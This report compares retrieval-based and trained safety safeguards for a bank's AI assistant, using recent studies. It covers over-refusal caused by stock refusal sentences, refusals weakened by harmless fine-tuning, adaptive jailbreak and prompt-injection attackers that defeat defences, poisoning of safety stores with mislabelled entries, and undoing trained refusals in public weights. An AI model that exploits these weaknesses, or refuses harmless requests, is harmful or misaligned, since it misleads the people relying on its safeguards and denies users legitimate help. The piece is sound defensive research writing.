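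The bank can avoid much of this problem by showing the guard the customer's question and the assistant's reply but not the leaflets. That won't work if the guard also has to check the leaflets, for example for hidden instructions.

### Why task retrieval is weak evidence against safety retrieval

Neither study tested retrieval as a safeguard. The search chose encyclopedia paragraphs that shared words with the question. These contained no refusals, labels or rules, and they made the model's outputs less safe. Safety Context Retrieval instead adds refusals of similar requests, which reduced successful attacks in Chen and colleagues' tests.

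The two studies show a weakness in training at least as much as in retrieval. Llama-3-8B learned its refusals in training, and its weights were the same with and without documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training mostly uses plain questions and doesn't prepare a model for tasks such as summarizing documents. Llama Guard also learned to classify requests in training, yet adding a few Wikipedia paragraphs could change its classification.

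Neither study tested safety retrieval the way a bank would probably use it, with leaflets and retrieved refusals in the same context. The refusals might restore the assistant's caution, or the leaflets might weaken the refusals' effect. The bank could test this by asking the same harmful questions with leaflets alone, refusals alone, and both.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Anything that changes a model's weights can weaken a safeguard trained into them. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on harmless data could make it refuse fewer harmful requests. Any company that adapts a model for its own use faces this risk. For example, a bank might train its assistant on thousands of good customer letters and find that the assistant has become more willing to explain how to commit fraud.

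In the largest recent test, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. They made most of these with LoRA, using 1,600 examples per LoRA run. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

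Llama-3.1-8B originally answered 0.7% of the harmful requests. After training on general instructions and answers, the LoRA versions answered between 34% and 59%, and the versions with all their weights retrained answered between 54% and 84%. One LoRA version gave a plan for robbing a bank in response to a request that the original model had refused.

Fine-tuning on general instruction data caused most of the loss in safety. Alpaca, a popular dataset of this kind, weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect, but the mathematics problems raised harmful answers by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B.

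A developer therefore can't judge the risk from the subject of the data alone. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work that attributed the loss of safety to examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) ties the loss to how similar the new data are to the original safety data. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, runs with the same model and data but different random settings also differed by up to 26 points, so the bank would need to test every version it trains.

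### The model still recognizes the harm

Fine-tuning could weaken refusals by erasing what the model had learned about harm, or by leaving that knowledge in place but making the model less likely to act on it. To tell these apart, Cao and colleagues trained probes on each original model's activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned versions.

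They took readings at two places: the last token of the request, and the last token before the reply begins. Between the two is a short piece of fixed text that tells the model it is its turn to write. At each place, they calculated:

separation = (average harmful score − average harmless score) ÷ spread of the scores

Each value is the result for a fine-tuned model divided by the result for the original. A value of 1 means that the probe separates the two groups as well as it did before fine-tuning.

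At the end of the request, the value stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including one that answered 92% of the harmful requests. Just before the reply, it fell to a median of 0.38 in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 0.87 in the others. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and the ones the model answered had moved furthest.

So the models still held the information that a request was harmful but refused less often. A bank that already screens requests with a probe could keep using it after fine-tuning if the probe reads the end of the request. The old cut-off missed at most 3% of harmful requests at that position, compared with a median of 39% in the weakened models when the probe read just before the reply.

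The harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, which made them easier to tell apart. On requests from other sources, the median at the end of the request fell to 0.84 in the weakened models. A probe detects only that information is present, so Cao and colleagues can't say whether the change just before the reply causes the weaker refusals or merely accompanies them.

### Damage that an English test can miss

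Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless items in English, Korean and Chinese. They then sent it harmful requests and used a guard model, Qwen3Guard, to judge the answers. The share of Korean answers flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, but they detected no change in English. The Korean share rose about as much when they left Korean out of the training data, so a company that tests only in English, or only in the languages it trained on, could miss the problem.

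The guard overestimated the damage. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team, who didn't know which version of the model had written each answer, each found a rise, but only about 40% to 75% as large as the guard's. An earlier reader, one of the authors, found no rise. The guard also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the fine-tuned model's Korean answers to harmless prompts, perhaps partly because the writing style had changed.

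Two attempted repairs used 47 of the original model's own refusals. One added five copies of each refusal to the training data. The other, SafeGrad, adjusted each training step to reduce its conflict with those refusals. The table shows averages over two training runs.

| Version | Korean answers flagged | Harmless English requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.2% | 9.6% |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 17.2% | 6.0% |
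| Fine-tuned with SafeGrad | 8.9% | 9.8% |
| Fine-tuned with refusals added | 6.2% | 15.0% |

Adding refusals almost restored the Korean result but made false refusals much more common. SafeGrad repaired less of the damage but kept false refusals close to their original level. Both repairs may work less well in practice than they did here, because the refusals came from the same set of prompts as the test, though not from the same items. Nobody read the repaired models' answers to check the guard's verdicts.

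### Retraining can damage a guard too

Guard models can also become less effective after fine-tuning, though the evidence for this is much weaker. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 items from Alpaca. They report that Granite Guardian refused 85% of harmful prompts before this training and none afterwards, with its answers now too unclear to classify.

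The test used only 20 prompts and detected refusals by keyword, which suits a chat model better than a guard model that outputs a label. By this measure, Llama Guard 3 refused only 5% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning and 15% afterwards. Granite Guardian's activations showed no difference between harmful and harmless prompts after training. That would be an extreme result for such light training, and it may be due to a fault in the run.

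Hossain and colleagues brought Granite Guardian's refusal rate back to 75% by penalizing changes to the activations that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. But a bank would have little reason to train a guard on general instructions. Sangfor's guard kept nearly all of its earlier skill after retraining on labelled moderation data.

### Training on one kind of request may not cover another

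A guard may also do badly on requests that differ from its training data. *RSafe* (2025) says that guards trained on a fixed set of harm categories often fail to recognize harm in new categories. It proposes training a guard to reason about whichever categories the developer specifies.

However, guards don't always fail on new subjects. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed some risk topics from a guard's training data and then tested the guard on them. Accuracy dropped notably only on copyright, to 62.2%. A guard that has learned about violence and fraud can probably recognize many other serious harms. Copyright is harder because a request for song lyrics doesn't sound dangerous. A question about naming a bank payment doesn't sound dangerous either.

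An unfamiliar way of asking may be a bigger problem for guards than an unfamiliar subject. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones, which often presented harmful requests as professional work. Every guard did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, was 57.2 percentage points less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones.

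Part of that gap may exist because the guard had seen the public prompts, or very similar ones, in training. The new prompts were also less openly harmful, so they might have been harder for any guard. In either case, a high score on a public test is weak evidence of how well a guard will handle the bank's own customers. The bank should write some test prompts itself and keep them private.

### Refusing requests that only look harmful

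Safety training can also make a model refuse too much. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes training that helped Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B resist more than 90% of harmful prompts, but their refusal rate for harmless prompts that looked toxic rose above 20%. A smaller model refused about 10% of ordinary prompts during the early and middle parts of training.

The paper explains this by the similarity between prompts. A training step that makes the model more likely to refuse one request also makes it more likely to refuse requests it represents in a similar way. This is how a model learns to refuse harmful requests it has never seen. But if the betting-shop customer's question is also close to the training examples, the model will become more likely to refuse it too.

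*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines which words lead a model to refuse harmless requests. It removes only the openly harmful parts of harmful training requests and calls the harmless wording that remains a "refusal trigger". In "What should I call my poker deposit so the card block misses it?", the trigger might be "What should I call my deposit?" Harmless requests that a model refused had activations closer to those of the triggers than harmless requests it answered.

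Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful training examples. When a lookup guard wrongly blocks a customer, staff can see which stored examples it used and add a harmless one. With a trained model, staff have to guess which training examples caused the refusal because the model keeps no record of them.

### Stock refusals cause trouble in training and in prompts

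The wording of the refusals also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each safety reply into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones, changing only the form of the safety replies. They also put two safety examples in the prompt of a model without this training.

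| How the model received the examples | Form of the safety replies | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Stock sentence and explanation | 39% | 2% |
| Training | Explanation only | 71% | 6% |
| In the prompt | Stock sentence and explanation | 52% | 3% |
| In the prompt | Explanation only | 81% | 6% |

The harmful requests in the table come from the MaliciousInstruct test set. Removing the stock sentence led the model to answer far more harmless requests, but also to give a few more harmful answers. The model trained with stock sentences declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the model trained on explanations gave instructions but still warned against blowing up a house. The two trained models were about equally safe on four sets of jailbreak-style prompts.

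Kim and Kim suggest that a stock opening sentence teaches the model to link refusal to particular words. To test this, they added the sentence only to training replies to requests containing the word "shoot". The model then answered 72% of harmless "shoot" questions, such as where to shoot a good photo, down from 88%. When they added the sentence to replies to requests containing other words instead, the share stayed between 88% and 90%.

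Even a friendly opening had a similar effect. When every safety reply began with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered only 44% of the harmless XSTest requests. Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of one raised the share answered from 39% to 55%, still well below the 71% answered without any refusal sentences.

Explanations worked best when they identified the problem with the specific request. Training on such explanations raised the share of harmless requests answered to 80%, compared with 66% for explanations that used only general phrases such as "this type of request". The bank could therefore leave the apology out of its training reply and explain that disguising a gambling payment defeats a protection the customer chose.

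The experiments started from models without earlier safety training and used few safety examples, so the effect may be smaller in a commercial assistant. But the results apply to both of the bank's options. A developer using Safety Context Retrieval could remove stock sentences from the stored refusals and test whether false refusals fall, without retraining anything.

### Failures, causes and repairs

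| Failure | Likely cause | How to notice it | How to repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant example misleads a guard | The store has no close match, but the search returns something anyway | Save the retrieved items and read those behind wrong decisions | Add relevant examples, including harmless ones, or train the guard on bad matches |
| A guard overlooks an exception to a rule | The search returns only part of the policy | Compare the retrieved passages with the full policy | Store rules with their exceptions, or include the whole policy |
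| kNNGuard misjudges long inputs | Long text changes the activations, and the stored examples are short | Measure accuracy separately for each length | Keep a second store of long examples |
| An assistant answers harmful questions when it has documents | Its safety training probably covered few tasks with documents | Ask the same harmful questions with and without the usual documents | Include documents in safety training, and check replies with a guard |
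| A guard changes its verdict when it sees documents | Neutral text pushes it towards "safe" | Compare its verdicts with and without documents | Show it only the request and the reply |
| Refusals weaken after harmless fine-tuning | The model still recognizes harm but acts on it less | Retest every version in every language, and have people read some answers | Add refusals to the training data or use SafeGrad, then check for false refusals |
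| A trained guard misses unfamiliar requests | Its training data covered too few subjects or ways of asking | Test it on private prompts that staff have written | Train it on varied examples of the new kind |
| A model refuses harmless requests that look harmful | They share wording with harmful examples, and stock refusals strengthen the link | Test it on harmless requests with alarming words | Add harmless look-alikes, and replace stock refusals with specific explanations |

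## How each method holds up against an attacker who adapts

A fixed test uses attacks written without studying the safeguard. A real attacker can read the reply to one attempt and then try something else. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) compares the two kinds of attack. Its non-adaptive attacker doesn't know which defence is in place and uses one fixed attack page for each case. Its adaptive attacker can query the defended system for up to ten rounds to improve the page.

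Whether a defence seems effective can depend on how it is tested. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that did well on a fixed test let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that the attack success rate against one trained defence rose from 2% to 96% when the attacks were adaptive, and argues that nobody should call a defence robust on the basis of fixed attacks alone. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) therefore reports only results from attackers who know the defence, and names the one defence that would have taken too many resources to test this way.

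### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

Persistence helps even an attacker who learns nothing. If each try works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k tries works is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a 2% success rate and 100 tries, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Real tries are not independent, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. If two in every 100 harmful questions always get an answer and the other 98 never do, someone who picks one question and asks it 100 times still has only a 2% chance of getting an answer. An attacker who learns can do better than the formula predicts. If the chance starts at 2% and doubles after every ten tries, at least one of the first 30 tries will work 76% of the time, compared with 45% if the chance stays at 2%. The bank might also notice the failed tries and suspend the account.

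### Training a model to ignore the disguise

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two forms of consistency training, which teaches a model to treat a disguised request like the plain one.

The output-level form trains the model on its own replies. The model answers the plain poker question, and the developer trains it to give the same reply when the question comes inside a story. If the rules change, the developer can have the current model write new replies and so avoid training on outdated refusals.

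The activation-level form needs no replies. It compares the model's activations for the two versions at the tokens that both share at the end, and reduces this loss:

loss = average of ‖h(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖²

h is the list of activations at one layer and token in the model being trained, h₀ is the same list in a frozen copy of the original model, and the double bars give the length of the difference. If the plain request produced activations of 2 and 1 and the disguised one produced 5 and 5, the squared distance would be 3² + 4² = 25. The average covers all layers and shared tokens. The shared tokens may be only the fixed text just before the reply, where Cao and colleagues saw the signal of harm fade in models with weakened refusals.

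Both forms of consistency training depend on the model handling the plain request well. If it answers the plain poker question, the training will teach it to answer the disguised one too. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only requests that the model refused in plain form.

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, output-level training cut attack success on the ClearHarm set of harmful requests from 67.8% to 2.9%. Across two test sets, attacks succeeded an average of 5.7% of the time after output-level training and 38.1% after activation-level training. But the output-level model answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful, while the activation-level model answered 88.3%. The test included some jailbreaks that were not in the training data, but no attacker who adapted to the trained models.

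### The same training against an attacker that learns

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, added an attacker that adapts. They trained five reasoning models with each form, using about 100 pairs of plain and disguised requests and 100 ordinary requests per model. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker, a language model with 7 billion weights, against each version. Each attacker was trained on 15 harmful requests and received a higher reward for obtaining more harmful replies.

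In the adaptive test, the attacker had 40 tries at each request, in eight sessions of five. Within a session, it could read its earlier tries, the replies and their scores. An attack counted as successful if any of the 40 tries worked. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate with fixed attacks, then with the adaptive attacker.

| Model | No added training | Output-level | Activation-level |
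|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% → 94% | 0.0% → 1% | 4.5% → 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% → 100% | 18.4% → 30% | 0.0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% → 100% | 51.0% → 36% | 2.4% → 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% → 88% | 14.3% → 57% | 11.2% → 33% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% → 97% | 0.0% → 15% | 1.0% → 0% |

Activation-level training held up better on four models and tied on the fifth. The independence formula fits these results poorly. If each try had an independent 14.3% chance of success, at least one of 40 tries would almost always succeed, but the attacker failed on 43% of requests to the output-level version of Gemma.

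These rates are probably lower than a determined attacker could achieve. On Qwen3-1.7B with output-level training, 40 adaptive tries did worse than the fixed attacks, so the attacker had clearly not found the best approach. It was also weaker than the people who spent thousands of hours trying to break Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. An attacker who wants one particular answer can also practise on that request, which can make a large difference. Against Phi-4-reasoning with output-level training, the attacker succeeded on 67% of the 15 requests it had practised on and only 6% of the others.

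Irpan and colleagues found that the output-level form worked better against jailbreaks, but they turned reasoning off in Gemini. Shah and colleagues think the difference comes from what each form trains. Output-level training covers the whole chain of reasoning, so a refusal may depend on the reasoning that leads to it. When Shah and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with reasoning that favoured complying, most of the output-level models complied, while the activation-level models still refused at least 98% of the time.

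Activation-level training lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 2.7 to 7.9 points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 points for output-level training. This test doesn't measure false refusals.

Both forms did much worse against prompt injection (instructions hidden in what the model reads). The fixed results below are averages over single attempts, while the adaptive results count a success if any of eight attempts succeeded.

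| Model | Output-level | Activation-level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.6% → 57.4% | 39.3% → 37.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.5% → 94.4% | 0.7% → 59.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.0% → 80.6% | 0.2% → 63.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 3.1% → 98.1% | 2.0% → 96.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 17.8% → 42.6% | 34.2% → 49.5% |

Giving the attacker eight tries explains little of the increase on Gemma. If each try had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of the eight would succeed about 15% of the time, but the trained attacker succeeded 96.3% of the time. (Another table in the paper lists both of Gemma's adaptive rates as 100%.) A developer who had seen only the results for fixed attacks would have thought this model almost immune.

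### Retrieval defences against attackers who adapt

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) contains the most thorough adaptive test of retrieval. After each task, a judge model reads everything the agent did. If the agent caused harm, a language model turns the failure into a short policy that states when it applies, what to look for and how to respond. For later requests, the system retrieves up to three policies, along with the more general ones that cover them, and adds them to the system prompt.

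Le and colleagues used two attack programs, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, which query the defended agent and rewrite their prompts based on its replies. They compared their system with Llama Guard 3 and with SafeHarbor, which also retrieves safety rules but does not learn from the agent's failures. The table gives attack success rates with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent.

| Safeguard | Fixed attacks | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming |
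|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.2% | 97.9% | 39.9% |
| SafeHarbor | 9.6% | 93.4% | 35.2% |
| Self-Evolving Defense | 3.1% | 17.8% | 7.8% |

SafeHarbor did almost as badly as Llama Guard against AutoDAN-Turbo, so retrieval alone does not protect against an attacker who adapts. Self-Evolving Defense had the advantage of learning from the same attacker during the test. In another experiment, with GLM-5.2 as the agent, the researchers stopped this learning after 100 harmful requests. X-Teaming then succeeded 13.4% of the time, compared with 23.4% with no defence and 9.4% when learning continued. The stored policies therefore helped with new requests, though the attacker was one the system had already been updated against. Nobody retrained Llama Guard on the same failures, so the comparison can't show whether updating the retrieved policies works better than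 retraining.

Self-Evolving Defense's lead over SafeHarbor was also smaller on other models. In the main test on GLM-5.2, X-Teaming attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Self-Evolving Defense and 10.1% against SafeHarbor. In a separate test on harmless agent tasks, the stored policies raised the false refusal rate from zero to 5.1%.

*GuardrailAgent* tests a narrower kind of adaptation, replacing words in jailbreaks with synonyms. The reworded jailbreaks evaded the lookup more often, but the guard detected more of them overall, apparently because they were easier to catch with another check, which compares requests with written summaries of attack strategies. An attacker who tried to evade both checks might do better.

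*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tests a guard written as a skill, a package of instructions that an agent can load. Attackers had three rounds to adapt to it. The guard reduced the success rate of privacy attacks from 43.3% to 8.3%, but in the most difficult category only from 53.3% to 43.3%.

The evidence for the other retrieval defences is less clear. Chen and colleagues tested Safety Context Retrieval with PAIR and TAP, but do not say whether these attacks rewrote their requests using replies from the defended model or the undefended one. The results given earlier for Class-RAG, FORTRESS and kNNGuard came from prompts chosen in advance, and those for Retrieval-Augmented Defense came from types of attack already in its store. These results don't show how the four guards would perform against an attacker who studies them.

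### Requests unlike anything in the store

Retrieved examples help little against requests that resemble nothing in the store, so an attacker can look for such requests. Chen et al. and Le et al. both acknowledge this weakness. In the *GuardrailAgent* experiments, a guard that began with an empty store soon caught nearly every attack built on a fixed template, but it did much worse against PAIR and TAP, which vary the wording more.

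One defense against adaptive attackers is to store general lessons instead of raw attacks. Le and colleagues tested this against AutoDAN-Turbo. When their system retrieved records of past attacks, the attack success rate was 42.3%. Turning the records into policies lowered it to 28.1%, and grouping related policies under general rules lowered it to 17.8%. A general rule can cover a variant that none of the specific policies describes.

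Defenders of retrieval can also reply that training has the same weakness, as seen when Sangfor's guard faced new kinds of attack, and that a store is quicker to extend. How much speed matters depends on the attacker. Weekly retraining kept up with most jailbreaks in the conversations that Piet and colleagues studied, but those users were not trying to beat that detector. An automated attacker can make hundreds of attempts in the week between updates.

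### Who can write to the store

Anyone who can add entries to a store can influence the verdicts that depend on it. An attacker may be able to do this without breaking in, because GuardrailAgent fills its store automatically from popular public datasets and research papers, and Self-Evolving Defense writes policies after interacting with users, some of whom may be attackers.

A planted entry in the bank could let a harmful request through or block a harmless one. The label-swapping test on Class-RAG suggests that false refusals may be easier to cause in a guard with strong safety training. Le and colleagues saw a mild version of this by accident when their judge model marked some legitimate tasks as harmful because one step looked suspicious, and the resulting policies then blocked similar tasks.

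The simplest protection is to control what enters the store. Chen and colleagues want a person to check new refusals, and a developer can stop automatic additions once the store works well. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) instead try to keep planted documents out of the search results. Both methods target documents to which an attacker has added text so that the search returns them for unrelated questions.

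RAGPart splits each document into pieces, embeds each piece, and averages the embeddings in different combinations. It searches with every combination and keeps the documents that come up most often. If a document has five pieces and each average uses three, there are ten combinations. If two pieces contain planted text, only three combinations include both. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that one planted piece is too diluted to distort an average, so the other seven combinations outvote those three. With three planted pieces, seven combinations would include at least two of them, and the vote would no longer protect the search.

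RAGMask hides a few words of a retrieved document at a time and measures how far the document's similarity to the question drops. If hiding a phrase causes a large drop, RAGMask removes it and ranks the documents again. The researchers tested RAGMask and RAGPart on two question-answering collections with four kinds of poisoning. Both methods made planted documents less likely to appear in the results, but they also returned slightly fewer useful ones. RAGPart kept out slightly more planted documents, while RAGMask kept more of the useful ones.

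Neither method can catch a false document that is relevant to the question, such as one that gives Berlin as the capital of France. Poisoned entries in a safety store would probably be relevant too. If an attacker stored "How do I hide a casino payment from my bank?" with the label "answer", the search would correctly retrieve the entry for similar requests, but its label would be wrong. RAGMask might also damage legitimate entries, because removing "casino payment" from such a short example would make it much less similar to the requests it should match. The bank would probably gain more from having staff approve each label.

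Training doesn't remove this risk, since a guard that retrains on customers' conversations also learns from whatever attackers send.

### When the weights are public

The attackers described so far can only send text to a system that someone else runs. But some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run a copy on their own computer. It takes no skill to leave out a safety prompt, a retrieval store or a separate guard when running that copy.

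Refusals trained into the answering model come with the weights, so an attacker has to undo them. This may be easy, since even fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals. Shah and colleagues found that activation-level training had shifted the model's activations in roughly a single direction. When they reversed the shift in Qwen3-8B, the model complied with most jailbreaks again. They did not test whether the defence still works after further fine-tuning. Trained refusals therefore give a public model some protection against casual misuse, but little against someone with the skill to alter it.

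A bank that builds its assistant on a public model is in a better position, because its customers have no access to the weights and can't remove its safeguards. An attacker could still download the same model and practise on it, and Shah and colleagues warn that attacks using direct access to a model's internals might get past their defence. But the copy would not include the bank's own store or any training the bank had added, so the attacker would have to test against those through the bank's service.

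## What each method costs to build, run and update

The bank pays to prepare its safeguard, a little more for each request it screens, and again for each update. Attackers who adapt force the bank to keep updating the safeguard, so the total cost depends on the number of updates as well as the number of requests. The bank also needs enough memory on its graphics processors (GPUs) to keep the safeguard running.

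Training the answering model is expensive at the start but adds almost nothing to the cost of later requests, because the model reads the same text as before. Retrieval costs little to prepare, but the software has to search the store and process the retrieved text for every request. A trained guard costs money both to train and to run.

### When training becomes cheaper

If two safeguards work equally well, training is cheaper than retrieval when:

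requests between updates > extra cost of training ÷ extra cost per request of retrieval

Halloran timed both methods on a DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights, using one GPU. The test also included OPAD, which needs no preparation but recalculates probabilities as the model writes each token.

| Method | Preparation | One pass over 115 test requests | Memory per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training (DPO) | 13.3 hours | 1.4 hours | 1.3 GB |
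| Retrieval (RAG-Pref) | 6 seconds | 1.8 hours | 1.7 GB |
| OPAD | None | 5.4 hours | 7.2 GB |

Retrieval added 0.4 hours to each pass, or about 12.5 seconds per request. If nothing needed updating, this added time would match the 13.3 hours of training after about 33 passes, or roughly 3,800 requests. At 1,000 requests a day, training would use less computing than retrieval if the bank updated its safeguard weekly, but more if it updated daily. Training would use less computing than OPAD after only about 380 requests.

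### What the timings leave out

The 3,800 figure is rough even for this test. Halloran rounds the times to one decimal place, so retrieval could have added 0.3 to 0.5 hours per pass, which puts the break-even point between about 3,100 and 5,100 requests. Halloran also scored ten replies to each request in the refusal test. If the timed pass included all ten, a bank that writes one reply per request would need about 38,000 requests to recover the training time.

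The training may have run longer than necessary, since Halloran reports that it converged quickly. Stopping halfway would halve the break-even point. The timed run also used 4,410 training pairs, although the paper describes a training set of 2,070.

A bigger problem is that the two methods did not protect the model equally well. The model refused 18% of attacks after training, while retrieval without training raised its refusal rate to 64%. The rule can show which method costs less to run, but it doesn't account for the trained model letting through more than twice as many attacks. Some of the difference in running time may also come from reply length, since a refusal and a series of tool calls rarely take the same time to generate.

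The rule also doesn't account for how long an update takes. An attack would keep working during the 13.3 hours of training, while the retrieval store would be ready in seconds. The bank might care more about this delay than about the computing bill.

### Staff time can cost more than computing

The same rule works with money instead of hours. Suppose a GPU costs $1 an hour and staff time $50. Based on Halloran's timings, training costs about $13 more than retrieval to prepare, and retrieval costs about a third of a cent more per request. If retraining also takes one extra hour of staff time, the break-even point rises from 3,800 requests to about 18,000.

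Labelling may not add to that difference, because both methods can use the same labelled pairs, as they did in Halloran's test.

Retrieval is more likely to save work in testing. If the models stay the same, a new example in the store can affect only the requests that retrieve it. The bank could keep a set of past requests, repeat the search for each one after an update, and retest only those whose retrieved examples have changed. Retraining changes weights that the model uses for every request, so the bank would have to repeat all its tests, including those for false refusals and for each language.

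But the store also needs upkeep. Chen and colleagues stored 100 refusals per attack for Safety Context Retrieval. If staff spend 30 seconds checking each one, every new attack takes 50 minutes, and adding a harmless counterpart for each example would double that. Staff also have to find and correct old examples when a policy changes. They would have to do the same if the bank retrains a model from saved data, because outdated labels would bring the old policy back.

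Automation narrows the difference in staff time between the methods. Sangfor's updates take 16 to 24 hours in total, but its staff spend only about two hours on each one. Class-RAG's developers, though, can change its store in minutes to hours.

### Why Safety Context Retrieval uses more memory and time

Chen and colleagues measured the overhead of Safety Context Retrieval on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

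| Retrieved examples | Total memory | Retrieval time | Generation time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 GB | 0 s | 48.9 s | 48.9 s |
| 2 | 59.3 GB | 12.9 s | 61.2 s | 74.1 s |
| 3 | 59.4 GB | 13.0 s | 65.0 s | 78.0 s |
| 4 | 59.5 GB | 13.3 s | 68.1 s | 81.4 s |

With four examples, the system used almost twice as much memory and took 66% longer. Chen and colleagues call this overhead "negligible" in their main text, but acknowledge in an appendix that it could slow very busy services. They emphasize the 13.3 seconds spent on retrieval, but the other 19.2 seconds of added time came from slower generation, because the model had more text to read.

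A customer might not notice the extra time. MMLU's full test set has about 14,000 questions, so if the researchers used all of them, the four examples added only about 2 milliseconds per question. The bank would still need about two thirds more computing time for the same traffic.

That percentage would probably be lower in ordinary conversations. Answers to multiple-choice questions are usually short, so processing the prompt takes up much of the total time. When a model writes a long reply to a customer, four extra examples account for a smaller share of the total time.

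### Three ways to reduce the overhead

The bank could start with a smaller retriever. Nearly all the added memory in the test went to an embedding model with 7 billion weights, about the same size as the answering models. If each embedding is a list of 1,000 four-byte numbers, a store of 50,000 embeddings takes up only 200 MB.

Searching can be fast too. *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration* (2026) reports an average of about 2 milliseconds per query for a collection of 100,000 legal items on a laptop, excluding the time needed to embed the query. An embedding model with 300 million weights would need about 0.6 GB to hold them and should run much faster than one with 7 billion. But it might find the right examples less often, and Chen and colleagues tested only one retriever.

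Prompt caching can save time on text that stays the same. The software keeps the model's calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard whose fixed instructions and policy make up about 93% of its input, so with caching it has to process only the remaining 7% for each request. The guard outputs a single token and has a median delay of 19 to 25 milliseconds.

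Caching helps less with retrieved examples, because they change from one request to the next. The model also has to reprocess everything after them, even text that hasn't changed. Suppose the bank has a fixed policy of 2,000 tokens, retrieves 400 tokens of examples and receives a question of 100 tokens. If the policy comes first, the model has to process only 500 tokens per request, but if the examples come first, it has to process all 2,500.

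Safety Context Retrieval already puts the fixed instruction before the examples, so the instruction could be cached. But the trend in the table suggests that the examples account for roughly 14 of the 19.2 extra seconds of generation, so caching the instruction could save only a few seconds.

The third option is batching, in which a GPU processes several requests together. This usually lowers the cost of each request, with or without retrieval. But longer prompts use more memory, so fewer fit in a batch. A smaller retriever would free memory for larger batches.

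Batching can also make customers wait longer, so the bank has to measure cost and delay separately. A system that handles 50 requests in three seconds uses 60 milliseconds of computing time per request, but each customer may wait the full three seconds.

### When retrieval is faster

Retrieval adds time when it lengthens the prompt of a model that would run anyway. It can save time when a nearest-neighbour check, which generates no text, replaces a large guard model. FORTRESS, which combines such a check with perplexity, ran more than five times as fast as leading fine-tuned classifiers. If retrieval is cheaper both to prepare and to run, training never becomes the cheaper option, and the bank would choose it only for better accuracy.

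Stored lessons can also make a small guard a practical alternative to a larger one. *LiSA* (2026) compares larger guards with a smaller guard that stores policies drawn from reported mistakes. Larger guards were more accurate but slower. The small guard with stored policies balanced accuracy and speed better. Another adaptive system, AGrail, added delay without a matching improvement. LiSA updates its policies separately from live requests, so customers don't wait for updates, and the computation for each update is spread over many later decisions.

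A guard that needs no training or store can still be slow to run. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) reports times of about 0.04 to 0.05 seconds for two dedicated guards, and up to 8.6 seconds for large general models prompted to reason about each request. The bank could write such a prompt in an afternoon, but the reasoning would add time to every request.

### Small fine-tuned guards

Small guard models are cheaper to run than large ones, and they aren't always less accurate. Ilin and colleagues trained models with 300 million and 7 billion weights on the same data. On WildGuard, the small model had an F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the large one. The small model also did slightly better on ToxicChat (0.23 compared with 0.21), but both scores were too low for either model to be much use there.

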